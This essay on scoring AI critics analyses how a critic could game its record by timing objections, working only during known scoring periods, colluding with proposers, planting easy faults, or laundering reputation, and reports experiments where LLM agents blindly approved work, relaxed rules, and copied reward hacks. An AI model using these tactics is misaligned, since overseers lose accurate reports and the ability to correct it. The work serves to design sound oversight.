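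## Can a critic gain by choosing when to object?

A warning is most useful while there is still time to act on it. Suppose a ten-week project has a design fault that would take 1 unit of work to fix in week 1 but 20 units in week 9, because by then other parts depend on it. If the track record shows only whether the critic was right, a flag earns the same credit in either week. The later flag is also safer to raise, so a critic can protect its record by staying silent during the weeks when the fault would be easy to fix.

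### Ways to exploit timing

Suppose that 30% of projects with a certain warning sign fail, and that test results in week 9 show everyone which ones. An honest critic forecasts 30% for eight weeks and is nearly certain for the last two, so its Brier score averages 0.168. If the overseer averages only from the first forecast onwards, a critic that says nothing until week 9 scores almost zero, and zero is the best possible score. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that most research on forecasting skill calculated the score this way. Only three of the 22 studies it lists filled in the missing days, and they used the group's average forecast, which still rewards waiting because the group improves as evidence arrives. Filling the gap with the original base rate penalizes silence more. If that rate is 10%, the silent critic's average becomes 0.200, worse than the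 honest critic's.

A critic can also gain by waiting, because an early warning may lead to a repair that lets the project succeed, which makes the forecast of failure look wrong. A warning that comes too late to act on avoids this risk. The overseer should therefore judge early claims by whether engineers found a real fault, even if the project went on to succeed.

The opposite strategy is to object to everything at once and quietly withdraw most of the objections later. It works if the overseer dates credit from the first flag but counts only the flags that remain at the end. In the running example, a critic could flag all 1,000 proposals on the first day, read them over the following weeks, and withdraw 885 of the flags. Its final record would match the honest critic's, with 70 correct flags and 45 false alarms, except that every correct flag would carry the first day's date. The overseer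 would learn nothing from the early flags, and any engineer who acted on them would mostly waste the effort.

A critic can also predict failure without giving a date. Events can confirm "this project will eventually fail" but never disprove it, so every such claim that is resolved counts in the critic's favour. The overseer doesn't learn how urgent the problem is or when to stop worrying.

A distant deadline removes only part of this advantage. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied forecasters who value early rewards more than late ones. If an event can happen early but cannot be ruled out early, and points arrive as soon as it happens, these forecasters do best by overstating its probability, even under a proper score. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe a forecaster who admitted to this kind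 of thinking on the question of whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster wrote that a Yes would earn a lot of points, while a No would probably take so long that they would no longer care.

Hoga and Lehmann also compared how 202 Metaculus users forecast events with a fixed date and events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Where the true frequency was 70%, the average forecast in their model was about 70% for fixed-date events and 79% for deadline events. The gap remained after they adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's two sets of forecasts. They attribute it to impatience because forecasts were too low in a small set of questions asking whether something would *not* happen. But people who overestimate the chance of sudden events would make the same error, so the cause is less certain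 than the distortion itself.

Monthly retraining on settled claims could teach an AI critic to behave this way even if it isn't impatient, because correct warnings of early failure settle before false alarms do.

Finally, a critic can limit its effort to periods when it is being measured. Suppose it reads only 100 of the 1,000 proposals, all during a scoring period it knows about, and reports the base rate for the rest. Its measured skill score will be 0.37, but its score across all 1,000 will be about 0.04. The overseer will then be relying on the critic's reports for 900 proposals it never read. CodeReviewBench measures continuously to prevent this. An overseer who cannot measure continuously could choose the scoring dates at random and reveal them afterwards.

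### How Metaculus scores a forecast over time

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is scheduled to be open. In its example, a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. Someone starts on day 2 with 40%, moves to 70% on day 3 and to 80% on day 5. Their Baseline scores, in which zero is what a constant 50% would earn, are:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
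|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

Someone who waited until day 5 to say 80% would average +14, while someone who said it from the start would get +68. Anyone who expects to score above zero should therefore start immediately. An overseer who uses the Brier score can't simply give silent days a zero, because zero is a perfect Brier score. The overseer can instead score each day's improvement over the base rate, and count a silent day as no improvement.

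Time-averaging also penalises blanket objections. Suppose a critic gives all 1,000 proposals a 90% chance of a fault in the first of ten weeks, then switches to the honest critic's forecasts. Its Brier score is 0.124, worse than the 0.090 it would get by reporting the base rate throughout. If it had said 10% in the first week, it would have scored 0.060. But Metaculus weights each forecast by exactly how long it stands, and under that rule a blanket objection lasting one hour would barely worsen the score. The overseer should therefore give no separate reward for the earliest flag.

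Questions that settle early need another rule, which Metaculus calls score truncation. The score is zero between settlement and the scheduled close, and that time still counts in the average. Metaculus gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve early only as Yes. If the average stopped at the landing, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. The first forecast would determine the whole score if the landing came immediately, but only a small part of it if years passed without one.

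Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired after a performance review this week and, if not fired then, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast that Alex will be fired by the end of the year is 24% this week and 5% for the other 51 weeks. A forecaster could instead say 99% this week and 5% afterwards.

| Expected Baseline score | Honest | 99% in the first week |
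|---|---|---|
| Average stops when Alex is fired | +36 | +68 |
| Average covers the whole year | +56 | +48 |

### A ten-week project that might fail

The same flaw would affect a critic forecasting whether a ten-week project will fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a test in week 1 ends the project, which is otherwise certain to succeed. The critic forecasts p in week 1 and, if the project survives, 0% for the other nine weeks. If the average stops when the project fails, the first forecast is the whole score after a failure but only a tenth of it after a success. The expected Brier score is

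0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (1/10) × p²

This is lowest when p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 53%. The critic would score 0.047 by saying 53% and a worse 0.082 by saying the 10% it believes. If the average always covers all ten weeks, the expected score is

(1/10) × [0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p²]

and the best forecast is 10%. It scores 0.009, against 0.027 for 53%.

The general rule follows from the same algebra. If the overseer gives a forecast weight a when the project fails and weight b when it succeeds, a critic that believes the chance of failure is q does best by reporting

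aq / [aq + b(1 − q)]

This equals q only if a and b are equal, unless q is 0 or 1. In the example, dropping the last nine weeks after a failure made b one-tenth as large as a. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains the general result that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. The overseer can value some weeks more than others, but it has to fix those weights before anyone knows how the project will turn out.

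The distortion grows with the length of the project. If there is a 1% chance of failure on the first day of a two-year project and none afterwards, the best first-day report is 88%. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the score used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and several related platforms. (They use "truncate" to mean dropping the remaining time, the opposite of Metaculus's usage.) The company behind the site told them it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem during an earlier tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but other participants voted against correcting it.

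Under score truncation, a critic that correctly predicts a failure in week 1 gets only one week's credit, although that may be the warning the overseer needed most. The overseer can solve this by giving week 1 a larger weight, as long as the weight also applies when the project survives.

### Paying for changes to the estimate

A market scoring rule, introduced by the economist Robin Hanson, scores each forecaster on the change it makes to a shared estimate. Suppose the estimated chance that a project will fail starts at 10%. One critic raises it to 40%, a second critic then raises it to 80%, and the project fails. The estimate's Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.36 and then to 0.04, so the first critic gains 0.45 and the second gains 0.32. If the project had succeeded, they would have lost 0.15 and 0.48.

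Under this rule, a critic that repeats the current estimate earns nothing, so critics can no longer profit by waiting for others to publish the evidence and then agreeing with them. The total payment depends only on the first and last estimates, so adding critics doesn't by itself increase it.

But a critic may still gain by holding back new information. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, showed that this depends on whether the critics' findings are substitutes or complements. Critics rush to report when their findings are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less once the others are known, as when two critics have run similar stress tests. If each finding is instead worth more once the others are known, the findings are complements, and critics delay as long as they can. Chen and Waggoner proved both results for strict versions of these conditions, assuming that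 critics can infer one another's findings from their forecasts.

As an example of complements, suppose a machine works only if two components use the same voltage. One critic knows the first component's voltage, another knows the second's, and a mismatch is as likely as a match. Publishing one voltage leaves the chance of a mismatch at 50%, so the critic that speaks first earns nothing. The second critic can then work out whether the voltages match, and earns the whole improvement of 0.25. Each would rather wait for the other to speak first, and the overseer learns nothing while both wait.

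Rare faults can also give critics an incentive to wait, even when they are all looking for the same thing. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2020) gives an example in which an event has a 2% chance of happening and each agent receives an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. One alarm raises the probability to about 8%, a second to 25% and a third to 57%. Under a version of the Brier score, the third report has the highest expected payment, nearly four times that of the first, so an agent who expects to be first will wait.

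If the market used the log score, the first report in this example would be worth slightly more than the second (0.0162 against 0.0153), and later ones would be worth less still, so critics whose errors are independent would have no reason to wait. In the case of the two voltages, the first critic would still have a reason to wait, because that critic's finding is worthless by itself under either score.

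Critics that can speak more than once have more options. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) studies a market in which Alice reports before and after Bob. Alice may gain by withholding information at first, or possibly by bluffing, and then correcting the estimate later. According to *The Structure of Signals* (2012), earlier work found that traders don't gain by bluffing when their signals are independent once the outcome is known, but can gain when their signals are independent while the outcome is unknown. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, designed rules that make honesty the best strategy more generally, but increase the worst-case loss for whoever runs the market.

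A critic that considers only its current payment has no such reason to bluff. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) notes that traders of this kind report their true beliefs every time. An overseer could try to train such a critic on the payment for each report separately. But if the overseer then kept the critics with the highest total earnings, it might still select those that happened to hold back.

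Critics with a stake in the decision could also exploit the last report. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) concludes that a manipulator does best by predicting last, when nobody remains to correct the estimate. Closing the market at a random time would make it harder to plan to be last.

### Sealed reviews and recorded positions

Sealed reviews, which the overseer collects before revealing any of them, prevent copying in much the same way as Metaculus's hidden period. A critic also has no reason to wait for the others and can't mislead them with an early report.

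Schoenebeck and colleagues add a payment rule for sealed reports. The overseer combines all the reports and pays each critic as if its report had come last. Under their assumptions, this can make critics report honestly and put in the right amount of effort. But if two critics find the same conclusive evidence, neither adds anything to the other's report, so both earn nothing. An overseer who wants every serious fault confirmed twice would have to pay for the second check separately.

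Sealed reviews also prevent critics from building on one another's findings. The critics that know the two voltages would submit their reviews without seeing each other's, and the overseer would have to notice the mismatch. A second, open round would help, but rewarding new findings in that round would encourage critics to hold some back from the first. Sempere and Lawsen suggest scoring forecasters partly on the accuracy of the group's combined forecast, so that withholding evidence would hurt a forecaster's own score. Group scoring would also let a critic earn credit for others' work, so its own forecasts should still count toward its score.

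One sealed review at the start is not enough for a long project, because new evidence keeps arriving. The overseer could ask for forecasts in weeks 1, 4 and 7, with the dates fixed in advance. Timestamps show who knew what and when, but each one should be attached to a specific claim. Otherwise a critic could write "possible problem with the power supply" in week 1, fill in the details in week 8, and take credit for seven weeks of foresight.

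The record should also keep every withdrawn objection and the dates the critic raised and dropped it. Withdrawing an objection should still hurt a critic's score less than persisting in an error, or critics will defend mistakes to protect their records. Averaging the penalty over time achieves this. If a critic gives a sound project a 90% chance of failure, its average penalty over ten weeks is 0.081 if it drops the forecast to 0% after one week, but 0.81 if it stays at 90% throughout.

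For claims with no date, Hoga and Lehmann generally prefer to ask whether the event will happen by a fixed day, and to withhold all rewards until then. An overseer could ask for the probability that the project will fail by the end of each of weeks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and credit all the points in week 10. This would show when the critic expects trouble and remove the benefit of being proved right early. If the critic expects the failure to come after the project ends, the forecast needs a later deadline, and the overseer has to keep the record open until then.

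### Credit for lead time

To reward early warnings directly, the overseer can weight the ten weeks 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The first week then counts for 18% of the score and the last for 2%. A critic that starts late misses the weeks that count most, and honest forecasting is still the best strategy because the weights are the same whether or not the project fails. If the overseer instead multiplied the score by five only when the project failed, a critic that believed the risk was 10% would do best by reporting 36%.

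Schuler and colleagues recommend the opposite, giving later errors more weight. Forecasting usually becomes easier as evidence accumulates, so they regard a late error as stronger evidence of poor foresight. This weighting may be a good way to rank forecasters who have already taken part, but for a critic that will respond to the score, it reduces the reward for objecting while the problem is still easy to fix.

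Schoenebeck and colleagues combine lead-time credit with a reward for new information. For each moment after a critic's report, their rule compares the group's estimate with what it would have been without that report, then weights the difference by how much information is worth at that time. A critic that delays loses credit for every moment it waits. The rule also avoids the waste caused by rewarding only the first report, which leads agents to spend money to be seconds faster than their rivals. The proof allows each agent one report and assumes that agents are equally well informed and have independent errors, assumptions that AI critics built on similar models often won't satisfy.

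Lead-time credit for flags needs more care, because a flag doesn't state a probability. Suppose the overseer awards 10 points for a correct flag in week 1 and deducts 1 for a false alarm. With a 10% base rate, a critic could flag all 1,000 proposals without reading them and earn 1,000 − 900 = 100 points. If the benefit of each early catch to the overseer is only five times the harm of a false alarm, those flags do as much net harm as 400 false alarms. The bonus should therefore be based on the measured difference in cost between early and late repairs, and the overseer should revise it for future projects as those costs change.

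## Can a critic and a proposer raise each other's scores?

A critic that repeatedly reviews the same proposer can gain from treating it well, because the proposer usually has a score too, such as the share of its work that passes review. The two collude when they raise each other's scores in ways that leave the overseer worse off, with or without an explicit agreement. The critic may approve work without checking it, the proposer may leave faults for the critic to find, or the two may trade favours across several reviews.

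### What each side gains

The critic's lowest-effort strategy is to approve every proposal without checking it. In the running example, this lowers the critic's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points compared with honest review and gives the proposer a perfect pass rate.

If the overseer scores a critic by the faults it catches, a proposer can raise that score by adding faults that are easy to catch. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are faulty. It catches 70 of the faults and raises 45 false alarms on the 900 sound proposals. The proposer then puts an obvious mistake into 100 of the sound proposals, and the critic spots every one. The critic now catches 170 of 200 faults and raises 40 false alarms on the remaining 800 sound proposals. Its precision rises from 61% to 81%, its recall from 70% to 85%, and its F1 from 0.65 to 0.83, but it still misses the same 30 serious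 faults. The proposer's score rises too if it is rewarded for fixing what critics find. An overseer who plants flaws can score them separately because it knows which they are, but it can't do this for flaws the proposer plants, because they aren't marked.

Trading favours takes at least two reviews. One agent reviews another's proposal leniently, and the other later does the same in return or supports the first agent's doubtful flags. Scores that measure agreement are especially vulnerable to collusion. Under Johnson's voting protocol, for example, a group large enough to decide the vote could raise its members' records by voting together.

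A critic and a proposer can raise each other's scores without exchanging messages or agreeing to do so. Training both agents on their scores can reinforce a careless draft that happened to give the critic an easy error to catch. Agents that keep a memory can develop similar habits without training, because each can see which verdicts raised its score and how its partner treated it last time.

### A game that rewards blind approval

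Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, studied unchecked approval in a game for two AI agents. The game has ten episodes, each with the same steps:

1. Each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or searching data, and leaves a log of everything it did.
2. The agents exchange messages in five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
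3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only after receiving the other's complete log.
4. Each agent learns whether its verdict matched the truth, receives points, and writes a private note that it keeps for later episodes.

The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, while messages can hold only about 1,000. The agent therefore never receives the complete log, and the rule allows it only to reject the work. But each verdict earns 10 points if it matches whether the work was actually correct, regardless of what evidence the agent had.

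Shi and colleagues tested ten models, and in 93.6% of the runs the agents came to accept each other's work without the log. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explained why in *PROVE*. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, an agent without the log expects 10p points from accepting and 10(1 − p) from rejecting, so accepting scores higher whenever p is above one half. In the *PROVE* runs, agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so blind acceptance earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting, as the rule required, earned 1.3.

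An overseer might try to correct this by adding a penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose that a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, and that accepting faulty work loses a further λ. The expected rewards without the log are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting still pays more unless λ is at least (4p − 2)/(1 − p). The penalty therefore has to grow as the other agent gets better at its work:

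| Share of the other agent's work that is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

An overseer would have to keep adjusting the penalty as proposers improved. Very large penalties also make training erratic, because rare mistakes dominate the reward.

These figures apply to a critic that cannot check the work. If a check always reveals the truth but reduces the critic's payoff by k, a critic that checks gets 1 − k, which is better than blind acceptance when k is less than (1 − p)(2 + λ). With no extra penalty, checking a proposer that is right 87% of the time is worthwhile if k is less than 0.26. For a proposer that is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.02. A critic that can check the work therefore needs much less pressure than you would infer from the table, but it still has little reason to check a very reliable proposer.

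### How the agents came to break the rule

The agents followed the rule at first. After a rejection, an agent usually learned that its verdict had been wrong, and it wrote a note about what to do differently. Luo and colleagues examined the runs that Shi and colleagues had published. Of 100 agents using Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent that was still rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

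Some pairs agreed openly to relax the rule, but pairs can also relax it without an explicit agreement. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran the same game with three newer or smaller models. GPT-6-Luna's two agents never made an explicit agreement, but each learned separately that accepting was rewarded. Once the habit had formed, both accepted without the log in 83% of episodes.

The arithmetic suggests that more capable models should collude more, but the results fit this only loosely. On the ten task sets Luo and colleagues used for comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, and both its agents accepted blindly in 82.0% of episodes. Gemini 3.7 Flash's agents did so most often, in 85.0% of episodes, although it solved fewer tasks than most of the other models. Gemma 4 31B solved more tasks than Gemini but colluded in only 14.0% of episodes. Models evidently differ in how readily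 they let feedback override a rule.

### Rewarding evidence

Luo and colleagues replaced the training reward with one that depends on whether the log arrived. With the complete log, a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Without it, rejecting earns 0 and accepting loses 1, even if the work is correct. Accepting without the log is now worse than rejecting at every value of p. An agent that obtains the log and judges correctly also earns more than one that rejects everything.

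They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 192 games of six episodes. The agents still saw the original points and feedback, which marked their rejections as wrong. In ten-episode games on new tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, down from 87.0% before training. The method also rewards each agent for solving its own tasks correctly. In a shorter run without that reward, task success fell by about five percentage points, because the same model does the work and the reviewing.

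The trained model also resisted a partner without that training. It accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner still did so in 69.0%. An overseer can therefore benefit from training only the critics, although an honest critic won't necessarily make the agents it works with behave better.

The artificial rule limits what these results show about ordinary review. The agents could comply only by rejecting work that was usually good, so an engineer might call their behaviour sensible. Before training, only 10.5% of their verdicts accepted faulty work. A real overseer who discovered such a rule would presumably raise the agents' message limit. When Cahyono did this, agents that had been colluding read the logs and rejected deliberately faulty work in 133 of 135 cases.

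The reward also needs evidence that a program can recognise. Luo and colleagues compared the messages with the log, and an overseer could confirm that a critic ran a set of tests before approving some code. But many objections depend on evidence that takes judgement to assess, such as whether a safety argument covers the likely accidents. Even the text comparison was unreliable when the agents could send complete logs. In about 64% of the cases it flagged as acceptance without the full log, the trained model had received the whole log in a slightly different format, or at least 90% of it.

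### Why the habit is hard to stop

Cahyono saved games once both agents had accepted blindly twice, then continued each one under different conditions. Telling the agents they would receive no more points had limited effect. They still accepted each other's work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Deducting 10 points for every acceptance without the log also failed. Against an agent that is right 87% of the time, the deduction makes accepting without the log worth −1.3 points and rejecting worth 1.3, so agents that cared only about points should have switched. Over the next four episodes, joint acceptance stayed between 66% and 100%. When a message explained the violation, GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 19%, but the other two models stayed above 80%. A penalty that would work in training may therefore have little effect on an agent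 that has already learned the habit and has only a few episodes to notice the change.

Once the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every game. Deleting only their private notes or only their past messages usually didn't. But clearing a critic's memory also removes whatever it has learned about reviewing.

### When training makes the two roles cooperate

Developers sometimes train one model both to produce work and to judge it. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers and then grade them against a checklist, with its own grades as the reward. It could raise that reward by writing better answers or by grading more leniently. Without safeguards, its accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 training steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes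 collapse". To prevent it, they added examples with known correct grades and a penalty for approving everything.

Training can also have the opposite effect and encourage faults that are easy to find. *V1* (2026) trains one model to write programs and to judge pairs of them, using tests to establish which are correct. If both programs in a pair are wrong, the model earns the full reward for judging them by marking both as wrong. It may then start producing empty or obviously wrong programs, because these are the easiest to judge. To prevent this, *V1* trains the judge only on pairs that contain at least one correct program, so a set of entirely wrong programs earns no reward for judging.

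A reward for improvement creates a similar risk. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critic when it identifies a real weakness, the writer follows its advice, and the revision improves on that point. This avoids rewarding advice that nobody can use. But suppose a writer could produce a first draft worth 7 out of 10 and a revision worth 8. If it starts with a draft worth 3, the improvement grows from 1 point to 5, but the final work is no better. The writer has a reason to do this only if it shares in the reward for improvement, so the overseer should score the writer on the quality of either the first draft or the final one.

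### What happens in larger groups

An overseer with many agents can change who reviews whom, but bad habits can spread through the group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that honest solutions could not pass, and told them not to cheat to pass it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

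Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. They may have learned from the record both how to cheat and that cheating was normal. Behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

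In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When links were random, 34% of agents cheated, compared with 26% when neighbours tended to know one another, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference. Vaid studied workers who copied one another rather than critics who protected proposers, but the results suggest that an overseer who keeps changing how critics and proposers are paired should also keep agents from reading one another's rejected work.

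Simulations of scientific peer review provide better evidence on pairing itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, modelled conferences in which members of a ring give top scores to one another's papers. Suppose each paper has R reviewers, its author has m allies, and there are A − 1 other people in the pool. If the conference assigns reviewers at random, the chance that a paper gets at least one ally is no more than

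E = Rm / (A − 1)

With 10,000 reviewers, four reviewers per paper and a ring of 20, the chance that an ally reviews a ring member's paper is about 4 × 19 / 9,999, or 0.76%. Even an ally's top score changes the decision only for papers near the cutoff, and collusion got 0.243% of the ring's papers accepted. But when reviewers could request particular papers and the conference granted 30% of allies' requests, collusion got 71.0% of the ring's papers accepted. A larger pool doesn't help prevent collusion in that case, because each ally's chance of getting the paper doesn't depend on the pool's size.

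### Random pairing for AI critics

The same formula applies to random assignment in a small pool of AI critics. Suppose 20 agents review one another's proposals, each proposal gets one reviewer, and each agent has one ally. A proposal then goes to its author's ally about 5% of the time. If ten of the agents run on the same model and all favour one another, the chance that a proposal from one of them goes to an ally rises to 9/19, or 47%. An overseer who counts agents without checking which models they use could greatly overestimate how much protection random assignment gives.

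Adding reviewers helps only if the overseer takes a lone objection seriously. With three reviewers, a proposal from one of those ten agents has an 88% chance of getting at least one ally but only a 9% chance of getting three. If the overseer investigates every serious objection, allies can rarely prevent an investigation. If the overseer averages the scores instead, a single ally can tip a close decision.

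Random assignment works best against traded favours, because an agent that goes easy on another's work cannot count on being paired with that agent again. It does not stop a critic from approving everyone's work unchecked. It can also weaken reviews that need specialist knowledge, because a randomly chosen critic may not understand, for example, how a chemical plant works.

### Different models and opposed payoffs

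Using a separate model as the critic prevents the problem that Dash and colleagues found, because changes to the proposer no longer loosen the critic's standards. Models with different training may also make different mistakes, but they can still learn the same habit from the same reward. When Cahyono kept the original reward but replaced one of two colluding agents with a fresh agent using a different model, the pair was colluding again within five episodes in 69 of 90 games.

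The new critic always began by rejecting, and how quickly approvals returned depended on which model it used. An overseer should therefore choose critics based on how they behave under misleading feedback. Two models from different companies that both drift into approval offer less protection than one model that doesn't.

Opposed payoffs change the incentive more directly. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names a requirement that a piece of work probably fails to meet, and the proposer tries to satisfy every requirement the critic might name. A separate validator checks whether the work meets the named requirement. If the proposer loses a point for each fault the critic proves, and the critic gains that point, the pair can't raise their combined score by leaving faults on purpose. It stays at zero even if they swap roles next time.

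The validator is essential because without one, the critic gains by alleging faults that don't exist. The critic's and proposer's rewards must also go to separate agents. In *V1*, each role had its own reward, but one model received both and could sacrifice one to increase the other. Even two agents whose scores always sum to zero may cooperate if the overseer offers a larger prize, such as keeping the agent with the highest score, and one agent has a reason to want the other to win.

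### Comparing a pair with others

An overseer can look for pairs that treat each other unusually well. The comparison has to allow for lenient critics and good proposers. If critic A reviews proposer B, a simple measure of favouritism is

A's approval rate for B − A's average − B's average + overall average

A large positive value in both directions, when A reviews B and when B reviews A, deserves a closer look.

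The test needs a lot of data. Suppose that every average is 88.5%, as with the honest critic, but A approves 97% of B's proposals. For that difference to reach three standard errors, the overseer would need about 127 of A's reviews of B. With random assignment among 20 agents, B would have to submit about 2,400 proposals before A had reviewed that many. Random pairing therefore reduces both the benefit of collusion and the evidence of it. Twenty agents also form 190 pairs, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag nine or ten innocent pairs.

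Shared expertise makes coordination between reviewers harder to detect. In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference with 100 papers and AI reviewers, some of which coordinated their requests for papers. Coordinating more than doubled how often these reviewers got the papers they wanted, and they scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. But methods that looked only at the requests detected little, because honest reviewers with similar interests also request one another's papers. An overseer can learn more from the scores than from the requests.

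Collusion rings may expose themselves by being harsh to outsiders. In the peer-review game that Li and colleagues ran with AI agents, ring members using a DeepSeek model unfairly marked down rival papers in 75% of the cases where they could, while other reviewers did so in 12%. Ring members told to care only about their own papers still did so in 39%. This harshness widens the gap that a pairwise test measures, but it also hurts agents outside the ring.

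Detection alone may change little. In the same researchers' larger simulations, where agents chose new allies every round, a monitor caught about 324 pairs per run, but the quality of the accepted papers did not recover. Pairwise tests also miss collusion that includes everyone, because no pair stands out. An agent that can take on a new identity can also avoid being linked to its history.

A critic from outside the group can catch what the pairwise test misses. Suppose an outside critic with the honest critic's skill rechecks 300 approved proposals, and someone confirms the faults it reports. It would find about 21 faults if the original critic had approved everything, and about 7 if the original critic had reviewed honestly and the two made independent mistakes. If both critics tend to miss the same faults, it would find fewer than 7 after an honest review, which makes blind approval easier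 to recognise. But an outside critic that has learned to approve everything would find no faults in either case.

The outside comparison should cover decisions as well as messages. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by how much worse a group does at its assigned task than it would by cooperating properly. In its experiments, agents with a private channel sometimes planned to collude and then acted normally. An overseer who read only the messages would have accused them of colluding, and would also have missed any agents that colluded without discussing it.

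### Is collusion between AI systems avoidable?

Much of the case for using AI critics on very capable systems depends on whether critics and proposers can raise each other's scores. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that collusion is avoidable. The conditions he lists as making it harder include one-off decisions, many participants, differences in their training and goals, narrow channels of communication, and little knowledge of one another's situation. Collusion is also harder if a single defector can ruin the plan. An overseer can create most of these conditions by using several proposers and several different critics, which is good practice anyway.

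Drexler argues against the claim that advanced AI systems would inevitably collude. To rebut it, he needs only one workable arrangement in which they don't, so showing that another arrangement fails doesn't refute him.

Opponents reply that this underestimates systems much more intelligent than their overseers. If 20 such systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they may find a way to cooperate that no human anticipated. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason. Giving two systems exactly opposite goals would remove their common interest, but nobody knows how to set a system's goals that precisely. Giving them opposite scores in a game is a weaker safeguard, because both may still want to avoid being shut down.

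Copies of one model pose a particular problem because each can expect the others to reason as it does and may not regard them as rivals. Drexler accepts that an overseer should often treat copies as a single source, and proposes giving the important checks to different systems. It is also hard to keep systems ignorant of one another when they have learned from much of the same text and many work over the internet.

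The experiments support part of each position. Collusion in the checking game depended on a particular reward, an impossible rule and a continuing memory, all of which the overseer controls. Removing the impossible rule stopped it at once, and training with a different reward nearly eliminated it. This supports Drexler's view that the arrangement matters. But the agents didn't need a plan or shared loyalty to collude, and replacing one with a different model often didn't stop them, so diversity is a weaker safeguard than his list suggests.

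None of these agents was trying to outwit a weaker overseer, which is the case that most worries Drexler's opponents, so their behaviour is weak evidence about it. An overseer who takes that case seriously would want safeguards that work even if every critic colludes, such as requiring evidence that simple software can check.

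## How can a critic exploit the rule that turns its record into a reputation?

Even after an overseer has settled a critic's past flags, it needs a rule that turns them into one number. Ye and Steinhardt used a common rule of this kind in their simulations of AI agents that could report their rivals. If checks have found v of an agent's reports valid and f false, its reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

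This is a Beta rule, named after the probability distribution behind it. It treats every agent as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one, so reputation starts at 2/3. One false report lowers it to 1/2, and two valid ones then return it to 2/3. The three imaginary reports prevent the first real one from setting the reputation to 0 or 1, and they matter less as the record grows.

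Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused agent. When that score reaches 2/3, an AI verifier checks the accusation, and the result goes on the record of every agent that contributed a report. A newcomer starts with enough reputation for its report to trigger a check by itself. An agent with a worse record needs a second report, either from another agent or by reporting again in a later round.

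### Mixing true reports with false ones

Suppose a critic files one valid report for every two false ones. After 90 reports its reputation is 32/93, or 0.34, and it will never fall below 1/3. Two of its reports are therefore always enough to trigger a check, even though most of its reports are false. Each check costs the overseer money and risks the verifier condemning an innocent agent. Ye and Steinhardt call this strategy reputation laundering. The valid reports can be about trivial matters, because the rule counts them all equally.

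The order of the reports also doesn't affect a critic's reputation under this rule. A critic can file 200 valid reports, then 100 false ones, without its reputation falling below the starting value.

One remedy is to count each false report three times:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f)

If half of a critic's reports are valid and half are false, each pair of one valid and one false report now adds 1 to the top of the fraction and 4 to the bottom, so the critic's long-run reputation is 0.25 instead of 0.5. But it stays at 0.25 however many false reports the critic files at the same ratio, and three reports at that level still trigger a check.

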